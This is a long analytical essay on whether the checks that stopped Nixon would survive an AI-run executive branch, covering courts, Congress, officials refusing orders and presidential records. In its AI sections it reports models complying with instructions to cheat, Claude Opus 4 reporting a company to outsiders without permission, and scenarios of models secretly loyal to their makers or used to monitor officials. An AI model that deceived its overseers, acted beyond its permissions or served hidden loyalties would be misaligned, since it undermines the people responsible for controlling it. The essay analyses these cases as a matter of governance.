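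Most disputes over compliance have involved lower-court orders. On 15 March 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered the government to turn back planes taking Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador, but the planes continued. Boasberg found probable cause that officials had committed criminal contempt, but an appeals court threw out that finding in August and later paused a renewed inquiry. Also on 15 March, the government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador even though an immigration judge had forbidden it. The Supreme Court told officials in April to facilitate his return, and they brought him back in June to face criminal charges.

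The Washington Post counted 165 lawsuits by July 2025 in which a judge had ruled against the administration. In 57 of them, the Post found accusations of defiance, some of which were disputed. In January 2026, Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 orders that he said immigration officials had violated in 74 cases.

Nixon agreed to comply within hours of the Supreme Court's ruling. Late or partial compliance, the newer pattern, is harder to punish because it gives Congress no single dramatic act to condemn. Judges also have limited power to enforce their orders, since a president can pardon an official they convict of criminal contempt, as Trump did in 2017 for Joe Arpaio, a former Arizona sheriff.

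The Supreme Court has also limited what judges can order. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), it held 6–3 that a judge who finds a policy probably unlawful can normally block it only for the people who sued. Challengers can still bring class actions or ask a court to set aside an agency's rule.

This would not have helped Nixon keep his tapes, because the subpoenas concerned one man's recordings. It could matter for a surveillance program like the Huston Plan of 1970. A victim who discovered the surveillance might now win protection only for himself, and most of the others would not know they had a reason to sue.

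### Congress after three votes to impeach

The House impeached Trump twice during his first term. The two charges in 2019 were that he pressured Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival, and that he refused to cooperate with the House's inquiry. The single charge in 2021 concerned his supporters' attack on the Capitol on 6 January.

| Charge | House vote | House Republicans in favour | Senate vote | Senate Republicans voting guilty |
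|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of power (2019) | 230–197 | 0 | 48–52 | 1 |
| Obstruction of Congress (2019) | 229–198 | 0 | 47–53 | 0 |
| Incitement of insurrection (2021) | 232–197 | 10 | 57–43 | 7 |

In Trump's first impeachment trial, Mitt Romney became the first senator to vote to remove a president of his own party. In 1974, Hugh Scott and Barry Goldwater expected at least 27 Republican senators to vote against Nixon.

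Clear proof no longer seems to be enough by itself. In 2021 the senators had lived through the January 6 attack on the Capitol, yet the vote to convict Trump fell ten short of the two-thirds required. Many of those who voted to acquit said the Senate could not try a president who had already left office. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, called Trump morally responsible but said the criminal courts could still deal with him. Three years later the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and so each institution had a reason to leave the matter to another.

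Republicans also have more to fear from their own voters than they did in 1974, when the party was losing special elections because of Nixon. Of the ten House Republicans who voted to impeach Trump in 2021, four retired, four lost their primaries and two won another term.

The November 2026 elections brought the party balance in Congress closer to that of 1974. Democrats gained nine Senate seats, their best midterm result there since 1958, for a majority of 56 to 44, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). They also won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, with a few races still undecided when The Rio Times published *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

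A House majority can impeach without any Republican votes. If every Democratic senator voted to convict, 11 of the 44 Republicans, or a quarter, would have to join them, compared with nine of 42 in Nixon's case. In the 2021 impeachment trial, about one in seven Republican senators voted to convict.

Control of the committees may prove more useful than the power to impeach. Democrats will decide which investigations begin, as they did in 1973, and they can issue subpoenas. They will also decide which nominees the Senate confirms, so they could again refuse to confirm a new attorney general without a promise of independence. A president can avoid that demand for a while by relying on acting officials.

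New laws will be harder to pass. The Rio Times notes that most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that Congress can give away power by a simple majority but usually needs two thirds of both houses to take it back from a president who objects.

Defenders of presidential control can fairly cite the 2026 result as evidence for Scalia's view that voters will restrain a president. But that result came almost two years after the inspectors general lost their jobs, and it has not restored any of them.

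### Trust in the press

Gallup found that 69% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the news media in 1974. In September 2025 the figure was 28%, the lowest Gallup had recorded. In the 2025 poll, 8% of Republicans trusted the media, compared with 51% of Democrats.

Trust in the press probably matters most for the president's own party. In Nixon's time, Republican voters generally believed the reports about the tapes, so their representatives could turn against him without first having to prove them accurate. A Republican senator who wanted to convict a president today would have to explain the evidence to voters who mostly distrust the people reporting it.

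## Who refuses an unlawful order when AI does the work?

Nixon needed officials to fire Cox, audit McGovern's supporters and slow down the FBI, and some refused. Several writers on AI argue that a future president will need far fewer people. In the "AI-augmented executive" they describe, AI systems would do much of the advising, monitoring and carrying out of orders that officials do now. No such government exists yet, so most of the argument is a forecast. The evidence so far comes from a few experiments, the Trump administration's use of AI to sort messages from federal employees, and a legal dispute that began in 2026 when an AI company refused to drop two limits on what the military could do with its models.

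### Why rulers need other people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and that these people can refuse. They cite the Saturday Night Massacre as one example. They argue that advanced AI could end this dependence, because a leader could replace people with AI systems that are "singularly loyal" to him. He would no longer have to win supporters for a coup, and strikes against him might achieve little.

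They describe AI far more capable than anything available when they wrote. It would outperform the best human experts at planning, persuasion and public administration, and could control robots that replace soldiers.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, written by a group of legal scholars for Lawfare, makes a more modest claim about the civil service. The scholars list several reasons officials resist orders today. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later president's prosecutors might charge those who obeyed, and officials have their own moral and political commitments. AI systems would have none of these reasons to resist. The scholars expect developers to build government systems to obey unless the law requires otherwise.

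Davidson and colleagues are less sure about that. They expect public scrutiny to push developers towards systems that follow the law as well as their leaders' instructions. But they think leaders will still demand loyalty, and that a war or another emergency could cut the scrutiny short. In one of their scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems that put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but he goes ahead. Losing them does him little harm because he was replacing the staff anyway.

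History supports the premise that people in government can check a leader by refusing orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea, where several military commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse. But many people obey, as Gray did when he burned the papers from Hunt's safe. The argument that AI would weaken this check also holds only if AI replaces the particular people whose refusals would have stopped an order, and whether it does depends on the order.

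### A model of the president's wishes

A president could also use AI to control officials more closely without replacing them. Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that the real limit on presidents has been practical, whatever the Constitution says about their powers. One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees. Those employees make many decisions that never reach the White House, and they can delay or quietly reinterpret instructions they dislike.

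Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts, which he calls "TrumpGPT". Agencies would run their memos and recommendations through it to check that they matched what the president wanted. The model could produce a presidential opinion on wetland permits or organic food labels, subjects that no president has time for. The White House would periodically show the president a sample of the model's decisions, ask whether he agreed, and correct the model. Rozenshtein thinks this needs only technology that exists now or will arrive within a few years.

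Such a system would threaten quiet resistance before open refusal. Johnnie Walters of the IRS stopped the audits of Nixon's enemies by locking the list in his safe and doing nothing. An official who tried that would be easier to catch if software compared every decision, and every failure to act, with the president's known wishes.

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded conversation with Rozenshtein, Jack Goldsmith, another law professor, doubted that a model could learn preferences the president had not settled himself. His example was a second American strike on an alleged drug boat in September 2025, which Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein agreed that Trump's preferences were unstable, but answered that the model would help least with prominent decisions like that one and most with routine work that no political appointee was watching.

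Goldsmith also doubted that the government was competent enough to build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded that it could not build the all-controlling version that soon, but said that making a president even 10 percent more powerful would be "a massively big deal". This smaller claim is easier to defend, and even that much added power would make foot-dragging riskier.

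The government has already tried a crude form of monitoring. In January 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation. According to Rozenshtein, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies. DOGE later asked employees to describe what they had done that week and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein reasons that the same tools could score messages for dissent or loyalty, but he gives no evidence that DOGE did this. He told Goldsmith he did not know how far the project had progressed.

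Little would stop a president from going further. The Constitution permits most monitoring of federal employees' work messages because employees have limited privacy in them. Meta could not have withdrawn Llama, because it had released the model for anyone to download and run.

### How much AI the government uses

The Lawfare scholars write that state-of-the-art AI has "yet to fundamentally transform" the executive branch, and they call the government's adoption of software slow and clumsy. But Rozenshtein reported in October 2025 that the number of federal uses of generative AI had risen ninefold in a year. The Defense Department had awarded $800 million in AI contracts that July.

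The number of AI uses is a poor measure of how much work AI does. A tool that summarises documents and an AI agent each count as one use, but only the agent, which carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, could take over an official's job.

The military seems to have gone furthest in using AI to do the work. Rozenshtein says that 20 people using Project Maven, a Pentagon system for analysing video, can do work that once took 2,000. Forethought cites reports that the armed forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in choosing targets in Iran. In these cases AI helped people who still gave and carried out the orders, but far fewer people can refuse a task when it needs 20 of them instead of 2,000.

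### 20 October 1973 with AI

If Nixon had had capable AI agents throughout the government when he decided to fire Cox, he would still have needed an official to sign the letter. Cox held his post under powers Congress had given the attorney general, and an AI system cannot be attorney general. Even Rozenshtein, who expects AI to spread widely through the government, thinks the courts will probably still want a human to appear for the United States. Richardson, Ruckelshaus and Bork would have faced the same choice. If a future president can do without such officials, it will more likely be because the Supreme Court lets him dismiss a prosecutor himself than because he has AI. *Trump v. Slaughter* left open whether he may do so.

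But AI might have helped Nixon choose when to act. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had talked about the plan to fire Cox on Monday, but Haig seems to have learned where Ruckelshaus stood only on Saturday. If the two men had written to each other on a system that the White House monitored, Nixon would have had five days' warning. He could have replaced Ruckelshaus first, or gone straight to someone who would obey.

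In 1973, Haig sent FBI agents to seal the prosecutors' offices, and they did as he asked, so the need for human cooperation didn't stop Nixon here. An AI agent could lock the prosecutors out with fewer people involved, by canceling passwords and door passes in seconds. The main difference is that the FBI agents' presence made the takeover visible. Bork could also send them away the next day, while an acting attorney general might find it harder to reverse changes to a computer system that the White House controlled.

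AI would have made the biggest difference to the work that came after Bork abolished the special prosecutor's office. Cox's lawyers decided to stay, and they were back before the grand juries on Tuesday. AI agents assigned to the same cases would not have made that decision, and whoever controlled the Justice Department's systems could have stopped them with one instruction, or told them to drop only the part of the investigation that concerned the president.

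If AI had let his agencies run with a small staff, Nixon would also have had less reason to fear the mass resignations that Richardson and Ruckelshaus expected if Bork left. But if AI had also organised the evidence, a new prosecutor like Jaworski could have picked up the cases quickly even after Cox's whole staff had quit.

AI would therefore have changed the famous refusals least. It could make much more difference to an order like the one to audit Nixon's enemies, because auditing consists of many routine decisions that need no senior official's signature. Rozenshtein thinks it would already be fairly easy to build a model that scores every asylum application and tune it towards approval or rejection. A few engineers could tune a similar system to pick a president's opponents for tax audits, and the examiners who received the cases might never learn why they were chosen. The engineers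 could still refuse, but there would be far fewer of them than examiners.

### How the numbers change

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of people matters. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and we assume each person decides independently.

| Who has to cooperate | Chance that each person refuses | Chance that the order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All of 20 people | 10% | 12% |
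| All of 3 people | 10% | 73% |
| Any 1 of 3 people | 67% | 70% |
| Any 1 of 10 people | 67% | 98% |

In the first two rows, the order needs everyone to obey, so a single refusal stops it. Cutting the number of people from 20 to three raises the chance that the order is carried out from 12% to 73%, even though each person is as likely to refuse as before. The last two rows describe officials who can replace one another, as in October 1973, when two of the three men refused and Cox was still fired. Even if each official is twice as likely to refuse as to obey, a president who can ask three of them will usually find one who obeys.

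Officials may not decide independently, because one official's refusal can affect what others do. Bork complied partly because Richardson and Ruckelshaus had refused, and he feared whom the White House would find if he refused too. In the Adams case of 2025, one prosecutor's resignation seems to have encouraged others to resign. Presidents also choose their officials. Mitchell recommended Johnnie Walters to Nixon as a man who would cooperate, though Walters did so only in part.

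The assumption of independence fits AI even less well. Twenty copies of one model have the same training, so they will tend to decide alike. If they always do, they are no more of a check than one official. If each copy had a 10% chance of refusing, all 20 would comply 90% of the time, while 20 independent people with the same chance would all comply only 12% of the time. But if the model reliably refused unlawful orders, no copy would carry them out.

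A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so someone who is refused can ask again. If a model complies one time in ten, and each try is independent, there is an 88% chance that it will comply at least once in 20 tries. A human official would notice being asked the same question 20 times.

### What models refuse to do

AI developers already train their models to turn down some requests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that people seizing power illegitimately have needed many others to help them, and asks Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier or an official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power openly and by a fair process, and whether courts and elections can still hold that person to account. But the constitution also tells Claude, for now, to rule out reporting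 wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. It also does not fully cover models that Anthropic builds for specialised uses, so it offers only limited assurance about government work.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says nobody should use the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. It ranks OpenAI's rules above instructions from the organisation that deploys a model, so in principle an agency deploying one could not switch these limits off.

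Written rules don't show how models behave. In one task from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025), people and AI models reported die rolls on behalf of someone who earned more for higher numbers. When told to cheat as much as possible, the models complied a large majority of the time, while fewer than half of the people did. General reminders about ethics had little effect on the models. Explicitly banning the specific form of cheating reduced it most.

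Anthropic found a different problem in 2025 when it tested Claude Opus 4. In one invented scenario, the model had access to email and instructions to act boldly while working for a drug company that was falsifying trial data. It sometimes reported the company to regulators and journalists without asking anyone. In the real world, it could have accused innocent people based on misleading files.

These experiments used models that have since been replaced, and neither involved a government order. They are reason to doubt that AI refuses wrongful instructions more reliably than people do, but they don't rule it out for future models. In theory, a well-trained model has some advantages, since it has no salary to lose and is not hoping for a nomination, as Gray was in 1972. But officials keep their scruples from one administration to the next, whereas a developer or a government can change a model's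 behaviour by retraining it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The largest dispute so far over an AI supplier's limits was between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic did not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

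In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. This chronology comes from the later court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

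Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. It won in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that one of the laws covers only sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", which did not describe a company openly enforcing its contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

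Anthropic lost in Washington on 25 September. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. By two votes to one, the D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority did not think the law required bad intentions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the supplied version of Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also pointed to occasions when Claude had reportedly refused tasks the government requested, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

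Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly and honestly enforces its own limits does not pose a supply chain risk under this law, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems closer to the purpose of a law about sabotage and stolen data. But the majority also had a fair point that a commander needs to know in advance whether a system will do what he asks.

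The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Lin's permanent injunction against the broader ban remains in force, while the department can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, reported that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported on 18 November that the government had asked the court to deny it. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted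 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

The Defense Department demanded only lawful uses of Anthropic's models, and the company objected to two kinds of use whether or not they were legal. Its position was closer to that of an official who resigns over a matter of conscience than to that of one who refuses an unlawful order. As in 1973, the refusal became public and drew in the courts, but it did not stop the government. As of 11 September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and were already introducing models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Replacing the supplier took the department months, while Nixon got past Richardson and Ruckelshaus in one evening.

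### Should a company have a veto?

If AI replaces the officials who could refuse an unlawful order, the company that trains the AI might refuse in their place. But nobody elected the company, and the limits it builds into its models can restrict what an elected government does. It may also have commercial or political reasons for the limits it chooses.

The Anthropic dispute suggests that this veto is weak as long as other companies will supply what one refuses. It would be stronger if one company had much better models than its rivals. A company has no veto over a model like Llama, which the government can run and modify without asking anyone.

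Companies also can't easily tell what a government is doing with their models. Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid companies to keep any data, and that the most sensitive work is secret. A ban on mass surveillance is hard to enforce if the company never sees the requests.

Relying on companies is also dangerous. Davidson and colleagues count the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. They fear that a company head could train models to appear obedient to the government while secretly serving him. They write that such loyalties would have been very hard to insert unnoticed in 2025, but that this might become easier once AI systems do most of the work of building new ones. They want outside experts to audit the models and governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Having several suppliers keeps the government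 from depending on any one company, but it also makes it easier for a president to avoid a company that refuses an unlawful order.

### AI that follows the law

Some legal scholars would rather have the law set the limit than leave it to companies. Under a proposal called law-following AI, developers would build AI agents to refuse instructions that would break the law, whoever gives them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to the people they serve and will break the law for them. Rozenshtein reasons that if developers can train existing models to refuse certain requests, they should be able to train models to refuse unlawful ones, though he thinks it is much less obvious how to do that.

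The law is harder to specify than a short list of banned topics. Forethought lists open questions, including which laws the systems should follow and how they should judge whether an action would probably break one. Davidson and colleagues add that an AI system usually knows less about its situation than a person would, so officials could mislead it with false information. The CIA's story about its operations in Mexico delayed the FBI for about two weeks in 1972. An AI agent with no other source of information might have believed it for longer.

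An AI system that follows the law also needs a way to determine whose reading of the law to accept. This would have been difficult with the order to fire Cox, which Bork believed was lawful and Judge Gesell ruled unlawful only after Cox had gone. An AI agent would have drafted Bork's letter without objection if it followed the Justice Department's view, but would have refused if it took Cox's charter literally.

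If the executive branch settled such questions, the president's own lawyers would decide the limits on him. The Lawfare scholars already worry that presidents use opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel to protect doubtful actions. Letting the AI decide is also risky, because if a model misread a statute, every copy of it might refuse lawful work across the government. As a compromise, agents could refuse clear crimes and pass doubtful orders to a named official who takes responsibility for them. That rule would have covered the destruction of the papers from Hunt's safe, but it would not have prevented Cox's firing.

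Richardson refused because he had given his word to the Senate, and no law made that promise binding. An AI agent that obeyed only the law would have had no reason to refuse.

Even a well-designed system offers no protection if the president can have it retrained. Congress could fund government AI only on the condition that it follows the law. But a president could veto the bill, or sign it and then interpret it narrowly, as Rozenshtein warns of any such legislation. He might also argue that Congress may not decide how the executive branch's systems respond to his orders, and after *Slaughter* courts would take that argument seriously.

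The Anthropic ruling adds another obstacle. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, the government could also label a law-following model a supply chain risk. A supplier would have a good answer, since the Defense Department says it wants only lawful uses, but the department would insist on deciding what is lawful.

### Is resistance undemocratic?

Goldsmith reminded Rozenshtein that the president, unlike the bureaucracy, is elected, and that presidents since Jefferson have tried to make the bureaucracy do what they want. He asked why AI systems that keep within the law under an elected president's direction should be called a dictatorship. Voters who choose a president for his policies have a fair complaint when officials quietly block those policies. Even Ruckelshaus thought that a president's appointees owe him loyalty when they merely lose an argument.

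Rozenshtein answered that Goldsmith had assumed the hard part, which is keeping AI within the law. He added that a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service may express the public's will better than one person can. In his lecture he had gone further, suggesting that friction inside the bureaucracy may be part of what "stands between us and tyranny".

This argument gives the bureaucracy too much credit. The CIA illegally opened mail and hid this from Nixon, which shows that independent agencies can abuse their power without a president's help. More obedient agencies would have been easier for an honest president to clean up.

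The objection therefore applies strongly to officials who obstruct lawful policies, but much less to those who refuse to break the law. Congress and earlier presidents were elected too, and the laws they made bind a president until someone changes them. An AI workforce that carried out every lawful policy promptly and refused to commit clear crimes might serve voters better than the officials of 1973 did. An equally efficient workforce that would not refuse them would leave the president's conduct up to him and the few people who controlled its training.

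## Would the evidence exist, and could courts act in time?

The officials who refused Nixon slowed him down, but he had to resign because of his own recordings, which existed because he had set up a taping system and then chose not to destroy the tapes. A president who worked through AI systems would leave a written trail without planning to, because these systems take in and produce text. The trail would help investigators only if someone preserved it and someone outside the White House knew to ask for it.

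### More records, fewer witnesses

Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because the systems write out their reasoning as they work and other AI systems can search those records for suspicious behaviour. When Dean wanted McGovern's supporters investigated, he handed Johnnie Walters a list and said the president had not asked for it. If Dean had typed the names into an automated tax audit system, its log could have shown who entered them and when.

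Logs are limited as evidence because the reasons a system writes down may not be the real reasons for its actions, and officials who know about the log can give their most sensitive instructions aloud.

The company that supplies a model may also have no copy of the logs, because government contracts often require "zero data retention". An agency can still keep its own copy, but investigators then have to get it from the people they are investigating. The legal scholars writing for Lawfare call secret government AI a "double black box", because national security restrictions hide a system that is already hard to understand.

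They also expect fewer leaks. People inside the government exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Developers will build government AI to guard secrets, so officials may give it their most controversial work.

Butterfield and Dean led investigators to Nixon's tapes. Only a few engineers would know that an AI system's logs existed, and they might never see what the president wrote.

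The case against Nixon also began with the arrest of five burglars. The Lawfare scholars point out that an AI agent could hack a rival politician without revealing that the government had sent it. Investigators might eventually trace the attack, but they would have no burglars to question, and nobody in James McCord's position to write to the judge.

An executive branch that used AI would probably create more evidence than Nixon's did, but fewer people would know about it, and it could disappear more easily. Jaworski subpoenaed the recording of 23 June 1972 almost 22 months after Nixon made it. A system that automatically deleted its logs after a year would have erased that conversation before the subpoena.

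### Who owns a president's records?

For nearly two centuries, presidents treated their official papers as private property, and Congress sometimes paid large sums for them. Soon after resigning, Nixon made an agreement with the head of the General Services Administration, which manages government property. The agreement would have let Nixon have the tapes destroyed. Congress responded with the Presidential Recordings and Materials Preservation Act of 1974. The act put his papers and tapes in government custody and had archivists return the private material to him and prepare the rest for public access.

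Nixon sued and lost 7–2 at the Supreme Court in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). *American Constitutionalism* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) reprints much of the decision. Justice William Brennan wrote that the law left the papers with executive branch officials, who could still withhold anything privileged. He also counted it against Nixon's claim that neither President Ford nor President Carter supported it. Chief Justice Burger, who had written the 1974 opinion ordering Nixon to surrender the tapes, dissented. He thought it made no difference who held the papers if Congress was giving the orders.

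The 1974 act covered only Nixon. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes the official records of later presidents public property. It covers whatever the president, the vice president and their staffs create or receive in their official work, including electronic records, but not purely private material.

A president controls these records while in office. He may destroy those that no longer have any value, but he must first get the written views of the Archivist, who runs the National Archives. If the Archivist thinks Congress may be interested, the president must give Congress at least 60 days' notice, though the law gives Congress no veto. Once he leaves office, the public generally waits five years for access, or up to 12 for some categories, but courts and congressional committees can get records sooner.

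### The fight over the law in 2026

On 1 April 2026, Justice Department lawyers told the White House that the 1978 act was unconstitutional. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026), they argued that Congress has no power to preserve a president's papers merely for posterity, and that the prospect of disclosure makes advisers less candid. They set aside the 1977 decision because it concerned one president's records in an emergency, and added that it was partly wrong. The executive branch customarily treats such opinions as binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*.

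The next day, David Warrington, the White House counsel, issued a new policy, *Records Retention Policy After Office of Legal Counsel Finding* (Warrington, 2026). He told staff to keep emails and other electronic records "as a matter of prudence". But he compared text messages to speech and said staff should keep a text only if it was the sole record of a decision or action, or held unique information. He encouraged them to put such information in an email or memorandum instead. A memorandum summarising Nixon's conversation of 23 June 1972 would have done him far less harm than the recording.

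Historians and a watchdog group sued four days later. The Justice Department would not promise to preserve the records during the case, Sneed (2026) reported in *Historians suing Trump administration say National Archives won’t commit to preserving presidential*.

In *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the government on 20 May. He found the Presidential Records Act probably constitutional, because Congress can declare future presidential records to be federal property and then regulate them. Every president had complied for almost 50 years, including Trump in his first term, and the government offered no evidence that complying had been a burden. Bates ordered White House staff to follow the act. He did not include Trump in the order, because courts generally may not give a president orders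 about his official duties. CBS News reported that the order does not cover Vice President JD Vance either.

The government appealed. *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the judges "hounded" the government's lawyer on 16 October as they looked for a limit to the president's authority over his papers. The judges do not appear to have ruled yet. Bates's order stays in force during the appeal, according to the case summary *American Historical Association v. Trump* (Dollard and Abufarha, 2026).

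The Justice Department is right that the 1977 decision concerned unusual circumstances, and Bates agreed that it does not settle the matter. The department's complaint about the burden is much weaker, because Warrington's own policy keeps most of the same records. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer quoted in KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026), thinks the administration wants the Supreme Court to decide the case and that Congress could probably pass a more "thoughtful" preservation law.

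### Does the law cover a president's AI adviser?

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, predicts that presidents will consult a model built for their own use. He imagines a set of AI agents that draw on classified and unclassified information and report to the president through a single interface. He thinks some of the resulting material may fall under the 1978 act. The president's questions and the model's answers fit the definition well, since the president creates the questions and receives the answers in the course of official work. It is less clear whether the model's training data fits.

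Even if the act applies, these exchanges might not survive. Warrington's policy covers only staff. The government's lawyer conceded to Bates that White House systems would not automatically save records that Trump made on a personal device. Bates answered in part that many of the president's records also reach aides, who have to keep them, but a private exchange between a president and an AI adviser might never reach an aide.

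A separate law, the Federal Records Act, applies to departments and agencies. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) covers prompts, outputs and audit trails, but does not treat them all as records. According to GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026), AI material may qualify if it influences an agency's wider operations. FedScoop reports that employees need not keep what they produce for "personal convenience". These rules spare agencies from storing trivia, but they also let an agency make the initial decision on whether material that might later incriminate it counts as a record.

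### Subpoenaing the president's AI adviser

Suppose a special counsel has charged two White House aides with obstructing an investigation, and she wants to see what the president asked his AI adviser in the week the obstruction began. If she has the authority to take him to court, her subpoena would have to be as specific as Jaworski's and ask for relevant, admissible evidence.

She could request specific sessions if the system kept a list of them with dates and times, like the White House daily logs that Jaworski used. A demand for everything the president had ever typed would look like a fishing expedition.

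Relevance would be harder to show. Dean and Haldeman could testify about their meetings with Nixon, but nobody else takes part in a president's conversation with a machine. The special counsel would have to argue from timing, for example by showing that the president opened a session just after a call from one of the defendants and gave an order just after closing it.

Most of Jaworski's tapes appeared to include at least one defendant's voice, which helped make them admissible. In this example, the only person speaking is the president, who is not on trial. Prosecutors could try to use his prompts as statements by a fellow conspirator, but they would have to show that he was advancing the conspiracy and not just thinking aloud. A request to draft a false cover story would meet that test more easily than a question about whether the plan was legal. If the model's answers included a warning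 that the plan was a crime, they would help show that he knew it was.

### Does privilege protect talk with a machine?

DiNapoli notes that a president's deliberations with AI raise the issue of executive privilege but does not try to resolve it. In 1977 the Supreme Court explained that a president cannot expect "full and frank submissions" from advisers who have no assurance of confidentiality. The best argument against privilege here is that an AI system has no career or reputation to protect, so the risk of disclosure would not make its advice less frank.

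But the president might hold back. Justice Rehnquist, who also dissented in 1977, worried that presidents would be less able to receive candid advice or "give candid instructions." Burger wanted to protect a president's working papers and diaries, and a private exchange with a model resembles both. DiNapoli's model would draw on information from across the government, so its answers might also repeat confidential advice from human officials.

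A court would therefore probably presume that the exchanges were privileged and then weigh the claim as the justices did in 1974. The special counsel's case would be slightly stronger than Jaworski's because the conversation includes no human adviser to protect. If she showed a specific need for the evidence in a criminal trial, that need should outweigh a general interest in confidentiality.

The president might also have a better defence than Nixon had, because a model connected to intelligence files could include real military or diplomatic secrets in ordinary answers. A judge might still read the exchanges in private and remove the secrets.

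In November 2026 the Justice Department claimed privilege for a legal memo on whether Trump could accept a jet from Qatar. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* explains that the privilege for advice to a president is harder to overcome in court than other kinds. The department would probably have made the same claim if an AI model had written the memo.

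### Who holds the logs?

Winning the argument over privilege would not get the special counsel the logs if they were gone. If the company that supplied the model had kept copies, she could subpoena the company, which has less reason than the president to destroy them. The president could still ask a judge to block the subpoena. If the contract required zero retention, the company would have no copies to hand over.

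If the White House held the only copy, the prosecutor would depend on the president and his staff for it, much as Cox depended on Nixon. Deletion would probably be final, since the government did not argue to Bates that anyone could recover records deleted today. The erasure of 18½ minutes of Nixon's tape left marks that experts could study, but a routine deletion schedule set months earlier would be much weaker evidence of guilt.

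A congressional committee would have a harder time than a prosecutor getting a president's records. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a dispute over Trump's financial records, the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether Congress needed a president's papers to write laws, how broad its demand was, and how much the demand burdened him.

### Ninety-seven days

Jaworski's subpoena took 97 days from issue to final ruling, even though the case skipped the appeals court. Sirica rejected Nixon's challenge after 32 days, and the Supreme Court heard the case 49 days later and decided it 16 days after that. AI tools might have helped the lawyers write their briefs, but both sides would still have needed time to argue.

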